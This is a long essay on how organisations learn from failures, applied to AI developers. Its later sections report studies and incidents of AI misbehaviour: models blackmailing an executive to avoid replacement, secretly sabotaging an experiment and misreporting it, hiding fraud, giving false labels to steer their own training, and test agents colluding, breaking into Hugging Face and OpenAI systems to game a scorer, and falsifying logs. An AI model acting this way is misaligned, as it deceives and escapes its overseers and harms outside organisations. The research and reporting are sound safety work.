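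An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of why variety might matter. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The airline could have blamed the pilot for one accident and the mechanics for the other. Because the accidents were so different, managers looked for something that linked them, and found that everyone had been hurrying to leave on time.

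Learning from other airlines is harder to detect in these data. Airlines that flew many types of aircraft had fewer accidents as the whole industry gained experience, while airlines with simpler fleets learned mainly from their own errors. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured the industry's experience by the total distance that all airlines had flown. This total rises every year, as do aircraft quality and the strictness of regulation, so it can't show that any airline learned from a rival's accident. Sometimes airlines clearly didn't learn from each other. British Airways recommended a change to part of the Concorde in 1995, but investigators found that Air France had not made it by the time one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

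The best evidence on learning from other firms' accidents comes from railroads. *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) compared the accident rate of each of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 with its aspiration level, meaning the rate the railroad could be expected to regard as normal for itself. Railroads close to that level learned mostly from their own experience, while those further from it learned less from their own experience and more from other railroads' operations and accidents. An AI developer that is doing about as well as it expects may therefore be the least likely to study its competitors' failures.

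| Industry and period | What improved | Whose experience the study counted |
|---|---|---|
| US commercial banks | Survival | Failures and near-failures of other banks and thrifts |
| Banking | Costs across the industry | New banks that failed |
| Orbital launches, 1957–2004 | Chance of a successful launch | Past failures and successes |
| Large US freight railroads, 1975–2001 | Accident costs per mile | The railroad's own operations and accidents, and those of others |
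| US airlines, 1983–1997 | Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures | The airline's own errors, and the distance flown by all airlines |

The studies disagree on whether organisations learn more from bigger failures. Madsen and Desai found that the size of a failure affects how well organisations learn from it. According to the University of Colorado Denver, where Desai worked, organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run. But banks learned at least as much from near-failures as from failures. Among airlines, each extra point on a four-point severity scale was followed by about two more accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. Dangerous airlines may have both more accidents and worse ones, so this doesn't show that severe accidents stop airlines from learning. At airlines with simple fleets, severe accidents were followed by slightly fewer accidents and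 incidents.

In a later chapter, *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum distinguish four ways a railroad can learn from an accident. It can analyse its own accidents, imitate what another railroad did after an accident, follow the recommendations of outside investigators, or obey new rules that regulators base on patterns across many accidents. The last two require an outside body with access to information from inside more than one firm.

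### Learning that may be a statistical error

In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated many records of 1,000 attempts by a firm that never learns and has a one in a hundred chance of failing at each attempt. They then applied a method common in this field, which predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and earlier failures. In most of the records, the method produced statistically significant evidence that past failures had made the firm better.

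The false result comes from how the counts of past failures and successes change between failures. From the attempt after a firm's third failure through its fourth failure, the number of past failures stays at three while the number of past successes rises with every attempt. The only failure in this period comes at the end, when the number of past successes is highest. The same thing happens between any two consecutive failures, so if the number of past failures is held fixed, past successes always seem to make failure more likely. But the firm's true failure rate is constant, and the method can fit this only if past failures seem to reduce the failure rate enough to cancel out the apparent harm from successes.

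A subtler problem is that running totals of random results wander over time, and the usual significance tests produce too many false positives on such data.

Bennett and Snyder used records of 41,704 liver transplants at 99 US centres to show how large the error can be. With the common method, every 100 deaths within a day of surgery appeared to reduce a centre's later risk of such a death by 17 percentage points. This makes little sense, as the overall risk was only about 1%. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent reduction was 35 points.

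They then ran a simpler test on nearly 112,000 transplants from 1989 to 2011, checking whether one patient's death changed the risk for the next patient at the same centre. If anything, the next patient was more likely to die, by about 0.7 percentage points. Earlier deaths, up to ten transplants back, made no clear difference. This doesn't rule out slower learning. The average gap between transplants was about nine days, so ten took roughly three months, and a hospital may need longer than that to change how it works.

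The studies of launches, railroads and airlines all used similar models. Bennett and Snyder don't claim to refute them, because the researchers in each case also adjusted their data in ways that may have reduced the error. The finding about varied causes is probably less vulnerable to the critique than most, because it concerns the mix of an airline's errors rather than their running total, and Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the previous three years. Kim and Miner's result should avoid at least the mechanical part of the problem, since they related a bank's survival to what happened at other banks.

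Bennett and Snyder also mention research by Staats and Gino, which found that individual heart surgeons did better after more successes of their own and worse after more failures of their own. The statistical error can't explain this result, because it would bias the result in the opposite direction. Differences in skill might explain it, though, since good surgeons have more successes to begin with.

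People who observe organisations directly are often pessimistic about how well they learn from failure. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but when asked what share was treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. Employees who expect blame have good reason to keep quiet about failures, and then even their own firm can't learn from them.

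### Failed firms that nobody sees

Although researchers can look up defunct firms, managers looking for good ideas usually look at surviving ones, and the business press concentrates on the most successful of those. Jerker Denrell, a management scholar at Stanford, argued in 2003 that this undersampling of failure makes risky practices look better than they are.

Imagine that 100 firms follow a cautious practice and each earns 10%. Another 100 follow a risky practice, and half of them earn 30% while the other half lose 10% and close. Both practices return 10% on average. But a manager who looks at the 150 survivors will see cautious firms earning 10% and risky firms earning 30%, and will probably copy the risky ones.

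The survivors would look the same if the firms that closed had lost 50%. Firms that used the risky practice would then have lost 10% on average, but nobody could learn this by studying only the survivors.

Finding out about the failed firms may not be enough. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) quotes Denrell as saying that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. Often the decisions were much the same and the difference was luck.

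An AI developer could make this mistake by copying competitors that release models after very little testing. If releasing models this way usually does no visible harm, most developers that do so will still be in business, and they will look fast and well run. To avoid the bias, an observer needs to list developers before anyone knows how they will turn out, then find out what happened to all of them, including those that closed.

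### Whether humanity's own record misleads it

No list of past disasters can include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from history therefore underestimate the risk of such disasters. The anthropic shadow is the set of events that observers could not find in their own past.

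Their main example is a volcanic eruption as large as the one at Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose that the chance of such an eruption in a given million years is 50%, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 2,000 planets like Earth, 1,000 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 100 of those. People would also survive on the 1,000 planets without an eruption. So 100 of the 1,100 planets that still have people, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times that fraction.

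More generally, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with the disaster in their past is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

This falls to zero as Q does. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence" in historical estimates of the probability of any event that would certainly kill everyone. For example, they criticise the argument that particle colliders must be safe because the Earth has survived billions of years of cosmic rays with even more energy.

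The arithmetic correctly gives what survivors will see when the risk is known. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that this is the wrong calculation for someone estimating a risk, who has to infer it from what they see.

The chance of getting through n periods with k eruptions in them, in any given order, is

Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

Here Qᵏ is the chance of surviving all k eruptions. It doesn't depend on P, so it doesn't affect which value of P fits the record best. The rest of the formula is the same one we would use to judge whether a coin is fair after k heads in n tosses.

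For example, suppose that people look back over eleven periods, find one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven. Their survival favours the lower figure by about 280 to 1, because hardly anyone would survive eleven periods at the higher one. Given that they survived, finding one eruption favours the higher figure by about 3.9 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, these leave odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of the lower figure, exactly the odds that one head in eleven coin tosses would give if the chance of heads were either one in two or one in eleven.

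Thomas adds that a historian on Mars, who could have watched humanity die out, would draw the same conclusion from the same record. People on Earth have no reason to disagree merely because they could not have lived to see a different record.

An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar case with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again with either gun. Surviving is evidence that the player picked the safer gun, and so a reason to keep it. Players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of living through both rounds, while those who switch have about a 0.1% chance.

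The essay concedes that the shadow would return if there were a great many inhabited planets and people compared themselves only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. It calls this choice of comparison group arbitrary, and "the same stage" has no obvious meaning for another planet. One commenter defended the shadow by arguing that nobody could observe the worlds without survivors, but has since withdrawn the argument.

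Survivors mislead people in business but not in geology, and one of Thomas's examples explains why. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this isn't evidence that the diet works, because the researcher would have found such people whether or not the diet helped. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be impressive. Denrell's manager is like the researcher who starts with the centenarians, whereas people who study the history of the Earth didn't choose it from a list of planets that had survived.

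So Thomas seems to be right that survival is evidence of safety. But how much evidence it provides depends on how long the record is and whether the danger was present. If humanity came through ten generations of AI models without a global failure, and the risk had been 26% each time, there would still have been about a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Ten safe generations therefore couldn't rule out a one-in-four risk per generation with much confidence. The record would be even weaker evidence if, as in Yudkowsky's argument, none of those models had been capable of disempowering everyone. Both sides of the dispute accept that history is a poor guide to new technological dangers. Thomas says that there isn't much to go on, and Ćirković and colleagues say that it is generally hard to learn about man-made hazards from the distant past. With AI, the problem is that so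 little of the record is relevant, rather than that the record is biased.

### From airlines to AI developers

Most of the firms in these studies used technology that changed slowly. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so the lessons of an accident stay useful. Haunschild and Sullivan predicted accident rates better from three years of past errors than from one. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in three years, so a lesson about a flaw in one model could be out of date before anyone has enough data to confirm it. Lessons about how to test models, limit their access and monitor them should last longer.

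The statistics also describe common failures better than rare ones. Haunschild and Sullivan had to combine fatal and non-fatal accidents because there were too few fatal ones to analyse separately. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so even complete records from all of them would make a small sample. None of these studies can provide the probability that a visible AI failure would lead developers to end the danger.

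Some differences make learning easier in AI. Developers use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so if Kim and Miner are right that applicable lessons are worth more, developers should be able to learn from one another's failures. A developer can also update a model it hosts much faster than Boeing and the US Air Force could repair 1,600 bombers. But a developer that trains a model against a test may end up with one that passes the test and still has the flaw, whereas inspecting metal doesn't change the cracks in it.

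The quality of the records matters too. Haunschild and Sullivan could compare the causes of more than a thousand errors because a government agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, had collected reports on them for years. There is no record of AI failures as complete. If developers report only their worst failures, researchers will miss the near-failures that banks learned so much from, and the variety that seems to have helped airlines find deeper causes.

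Researchers would need sound methods as well as better data. Bennett and Snyder suggest studying which practices strengthen learning from failure, instead of trying to infer learning from total numbers of failures and successes. For AI, researchers could compare developers that investigate their competitors' incidents with developers that don't, and check whether the same kind of failure then becomes rarer in the first group.

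## Tests of whether different developers' models share harmful dispositions

One developer's failure is most useful to another when both have trained models with the same flaw. But if many models share a flaw, they may fail at around the same time, and then the first failure could come too late to help anyone.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the most advanced AI systems would probably be very alike. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so he expected most organisations to use copies of the first one. Competitors that trained their own would copy the method that had already worked, because a failed run would be so expensive. The early systems would also help build later ones, which would tend to have similar dispositions.

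Hubinger concluded that the systems in use would be either all safe or all dangerous. If the first system had harmful aims that its developer missed, the others would share them. A lone deceptive system might act early, before a system with different aims replaced it, but many systems with the same aims would have no reason to hurry. They could wait until they were sure to win and then act together, so no earlier, smaller failure would warn developers.

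A critic replied at the time that systems built from the same algorithms can still behave differently, because developers adjust them for different tasks with different data. The critic also expected warnings from systems too incompetent to deceive successfully, and from researchers who exposed deception in the laboratory. Hubinger answered that developers would usually catch an incompetent deceiver during training and not release it. The critic readily agreed to count catching one in training as a warning shot.

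Leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each train their own models. The rest of the argument depends on how similar those models are, and researchers can partly measure this.

### What similarity does to warnings

Suppose that each of two developers has a probability p of training a model with some harmful disposition. Let ρ be the correlation between the two outcomes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The chance that both models have the disposition is

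p² + ρp(1 − p),

and if the first model turns out to have it, the chance that the second does too is

p + ρ(1 − p).

With p at 30%, this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both models have the disposition | The second has it, given that the first does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

With no correlation, the second developer learns nothing about its own model from the first developer's failure, except perhaps that such a disposition is possible. With a correlation of 0.5, it should more than double its estimate of the chance that its own model has the disposition, and start looking for it. But the same correlation also makes it about twice as likely that both models have the disposition, so that one event could set off both. The correlation doesn't increase the average number of dangerous models, and it raises the chance that neither developer has one from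 49% to 59.5%.

### Mistakes that models have in common

Most of the data on similarity between models comes from wrong answers to test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349, each covering more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Good models often agree because they are both right, so the paper looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On the smaller leaderboard they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

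Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even across companies and designs. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so someone who wanted independent opinions could easily have picked them.

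Shared errors can have large effects even when the models are not copies of one another. In a simulation of up to 20 firms hiring for the same job, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% got no interview.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

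κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, so κ is 0 for such a pair and higher for models that make the same mistakes. This version of κ also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

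They also had nine models grade other models' free-text answers. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A developer that uses a competitor's model to check its own may therefore miss mistakes that both models make.

Models share errors in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o and by Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

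Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5) to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, two judges that each err in 8% of cases would both err in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the three models was right in 93.3% of cases, while three independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in about 98%.

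They convert this into an effective number of judges,

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which for three judges and a correlation of 0.56 is only 1.4. On 300 cases from a safety dataset the correlation was 0.60.

Whether two models came from the same company made little difference to how closely their errors correlated. On the first dataset, the average correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Google models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.59, and errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than between families.

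Ability made a big difference, with a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller, openly available ones. A developer that wants independent checks might therefore do better to mix strong and weak models than to buy strong ones from several companies. However, the weaker models may not be able to follow what the stronger ones are doing, a problem Cotra pointed out about policing conspiracies.

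Some of this similarity may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. Suppose 4% of the answers in a key are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 4% of the cases. The judges would then appear to err in about 8% of cases, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the key, which hardly changed the correlation. But their ten judges were smaller and were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few bad labels affect the correlation much less for such judges than for judges that are almost always right. Hossain and colleagues say their experiment doesn't identify the cause of the shared errors.

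These are mostly errors of knowledge and judgment. Two models that get the same history question wrong may still act differently when they have a chance to harm someone.

### Harmful behaviour in staged situations

In 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests of 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played an AI agent that handled email for a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. The agent had instructions to serve American interests, which the company was abandoning, and nobody told it to blackmail anyone.

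Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4o did so in only 15% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in 9%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after the researchers made a small addition to it. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models, but no model misbehaved when the researchers removed both.

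The researchers deliberately blocked the honest alternatives. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the rest of the board. The results therefore show what models from many developers would do when those alternatives are blocked, but not how often they would face that situation. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

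The similarity between developers' models didn't last. *From 8B to Frontier* describes a 2026 rerun with 22 models from nine developers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never blackmailed anyone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. The same project's earlier study of smaller models, *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models*, also found that blackmail varied with the model's family, not its size, and attributed this to differences in safety training.

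OpenAI's rate fell from 91% with GPT-4.1 to almost nothing after Anthropic published its results and code, but nobody has shown that OpenAI made changes because of what it learned from Anthropic's tests. Two other developers with the same information still had models that failed. The newest models may also have learned to recognise a famous test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly identified the scenario as a test, and in the 2025 experiments, Claude had misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real.

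A model that behaves well in one scenario may behave badly in another. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed the executive, but it leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, went looking for new kinds of failure in current models. Three of their scenarios allow comparisons between developers:

- An agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's input with zeros in one run, reported success, and admitted the change only when a manager asked direct questions.
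- The founder of a failing start-up asks an agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder.
- A model has to label whether another model obeyed its instructions, and learns that a truthful label will help to train away a refusal that it may consider right.

The table combines these results with the blackmail rates from the rerun. The blackmail figures come from 100 runs per model, the sabotage and fraud figures from 20, and the labelling figures from 90.

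| Model | Blackmail | Secret sabotage | Altering records to hide fraud | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 15% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 55% | 30% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 95–99% | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 71% | 5% | 85% | 14% |

No model in the table is the worst at everything, and each developer's models have a different profile. For example, one company's models share a disposition to give false labels. All five Claude models that the researchers tested with extended reasoning did so in 62% to 86% of cases. When the researchers reversed the consequences, so that the false label would train away the refusal, Claude Opus 4.8's rate dropped from 74% to 3%. This is strong evidence that the model was trying to influence the training.

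Different developers' models share general tendencies more often than specific ones. All twelve models in the sabotage scenario sometimes interfered with the experiment without permission, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 ever hid the interference. A developer that heard only about Gemini's secret sabotage might check its own models for secrecy, find none, and miss their tendency to overrule their managers.

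Lynch and colleagues warn against treating the rates as a ranking. They looked for scenarios that produced striking failures and refined them on particular models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the sabotage case. The labelling test used refusals that tend to affect how Claude models behave, and the researchers didn't search as hard for issues that might trigger similar behaviour in other companies' models. A low rate could mean either that a model lacks the disposition or that nobody has found what triggers it.

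### Similar answers and shared triggers

The researchers present every model with the same emergency in these tests. In deployment, models have different users and encounter different emergencies, so two models could share a disposition and still fail at different times.

Suppose that two developers' models would both blackmail someone who tried to replace them, and that each will face this situation once in the coming year. If the two dates are random and unrelated, they will be about four months apart on average, so the second developer will often have time to hear about the first case and change its model. But if both replacements follow from the same event, such as a law that forces companies to withdraw certain models on a given day, the failures will happen together. The models would score the same on the blackmail test in either case, so the test can't distinguish the slow correlation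 that Carlsmith thinks people could survive from the sudden kind that leaves hardly any time to respond.

Models that react differently to blackmail opportunities might still react alike to a war or to another AI system's attempted takeover, so different test scores don't prove safety. Testers can write a fictional takeover into a prompt, but a model may not believe it. They also usually test one model at a time, so they don't learn whether one agent's takeover attempt would encourage others to join in.

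### How one disposition could reach many developers

Developers could produce the same disposition independently because they train their models in similar ways. Most now use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and a grader, often another program, rewards the successful ones. A model trained this way might learn to do what its users want or to do whatever the grader rewards, and both usually earn the same reward.

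In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested which of these was happening. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

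In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy because it helps with every type of task, unlike knowing how to fix one type of bug.

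If this is right, any developer that trains a model on a wide range of automatically graded tasks will push it towards seeking reward, even without copying anything from a competitor. The evidence so far is a theory and one training run at one company. Repeating the o3 experiment on other developers' models would show whether the tendency is common. Some training does not seem to make models more similar. When Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models as judges, the models' errors became slightly less correlated.

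Shared data could have a similar effect. Language models first learn from enormous collections of text, and different developers' collections may overlap. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) discusses research on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Other researchers traced this to representations of evil characters that the model had formed while learning from text. Models from several developers might all contain such representations, but each developer would have to make a similar mistake in later training to bring them out.

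Finally, a developer can train its model on the outputs of someone else's, a practice known as distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. The accusation is evidence that developers may often train on each other's models' outputs, but it doesn't show that harmful dispositions have spread this way. The blackmail results don't suggest that distillation makes models the same in every respect, since DeepSeek's models still blackmailed in nearly every run after the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had stopped.

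### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that filtering out harmful content might not be enough to protect a company that trains on another model's outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became fond of cats too, although cats never appeared in the data. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model.

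The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, the models developers start from before any specialised training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theoretical explanation. A teacher acquires a trait through small changes to its internal numerical settings. If a student starts from the same settings as the teacher did, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject pushes its settings in a similar direction. A student that starts from unrelated settings can learn to imitate the same outputs through quite different changes, which needn't give it the trait.

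Several later experiments also found no transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports failed attempts to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, in both directions. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead. A teacher trained to count letters passed some of this ability to a student built on the same model, through answers to unrelated questions. In the most successful version, the student's accuracy rose by about 32 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, no better than before.

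But traits do sometimes pass between models of different designs. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small models, varying their starting settings, training data, size and design one by one. They counted a trial as a clear success if the student favoured the teacher's chosen animal more than any of the comparison students did. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of trials succeeded, and the typical success raised the probability of naming the animal by 35 percentage points. When their designs differed, 14% succeeded, and the typical increase was 2.5 points. Some models were good teachers but poor students, so a trait might pass easily from one developer's model to another's but hardly at all in reverse.

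*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for somewhat larger models. A Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, and a Llama student did so in only a few percent. These figures come from one training run per setting.

Ordinary prose may transmit preferences between models better than numbers do. Both Tang and colleagues and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cite experiments in which preferences passed between different model families through natural language, in some cases after researchers had filtered the text. Companies that distil a competitor's model would mostly collect prose and code, so the weak results with numbers are only partly reassuring.

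A hidden trait is therefore most likely to spread between successive models from one developer, or between companies that build on the same openly available base model. These experiments mostly involve harmless preferences, such as a liking for cats, which are much simpler than a disposition to deceive people once it is safe to do so. A developer that discovers a harmful disposition in its model should still tell anyone who has trained on that model's outputs, especially if they began with the same base model.

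### Whether different safety methods fail together

Even if developers' models had different flaws, their safety methods might all fail in the same conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. For each method, they asked whether any of seven conditions would give it a real chance of failing:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
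- models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals
- AI systems collude
- something triggers emergent misalignment
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
- good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way

| Method | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 |
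| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
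| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |

The first three methods are inexpensive and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses: capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, the difficulty of judging work, and dangerous generalisation. Two companies that rely on these methods could fail for the same reason even if their models looked very different in tests. Adding safeguards helps much less when they share a cause of failure, as in the earlier calculation with five safeguards.

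Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalisation. But nobody has demonstrated debate as part of a highly capable general system. In theory, Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the problems, but they would probably cost too much or perform too poorly for companies to adopt them voluntarily.

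Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its numbers should not be given much weight because they are based on the researchers' judgment and count every condition equally, however likely it is. In a few places, their discussion is also less favourable than their table. For instance, they rate iterated amplification in the table as having no problems with deception or collusion, but write in the discussion that it may be prone to both.

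The comparison is more useful for choosing a response to someone else's failure. Suppose a competitor's model got through training on human feedback by pretending to share its developer's goals. A developer that switched to AI feedback would gain little, because a model could deceive an AI rater in the same way. Debate might expose the pretence, if developers can make it work with the resources they are willing to commit.

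## The 2026 AI break-ins and the searches they set off at other developers

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Similar cases at Meta and Google became public in August and September. These break-ins are the clearest example so far of developers learning from one another after an AI failure.

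All of these failures were local, and the victims could largely recover from them. Hugging Face, for example, cut off the agents, cancelled the stolen credentials and stayed in business. Some of the harm was permanent, since nobody can take back data that an agent has copied, but that permanent harm was small.

### Agents that worked together to cheat on a test

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public models, to see what the models were capable of.

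*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't offer a way in. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI meant each one to work alone. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task to get information for the group.

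Within hours, the agents had worked out what the flags were. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and thought the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about understanding the scorer than about stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

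The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. It did let them run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtain a limited amount of private data and get credentials for the company's messaging system. From 13 July the agents also attacked OpenAI's own research computers, and on 19 July they gained full control of one cluster.

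In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials. Where the agents explained themselves, they wanted to trick the automated scorer, not people. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed better forgeries.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one it had asked them to add. The investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had used during training since May, the later attack on OpenAI's own computers, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They estimate that they had access to a little over 90% of the agents'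 activity on the message board.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for Cotra's team, and about 5% of the attacking agents were running the same model. In its reading for the team, it made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it tended to accept an attacker's account of its own behaviour. The investigators also worried that a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this worry affected some of their judgment calls.

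Because of these limits, the exact numbers are uncertain, and there may have been more deception than the report describes. The limits hardly affect the main finding that hundreds of agents joined an attack no person had asked for. Hugging Face's own records, which include more than 17,000 logged events, support this finding.

### How OpenAI missed its own warning

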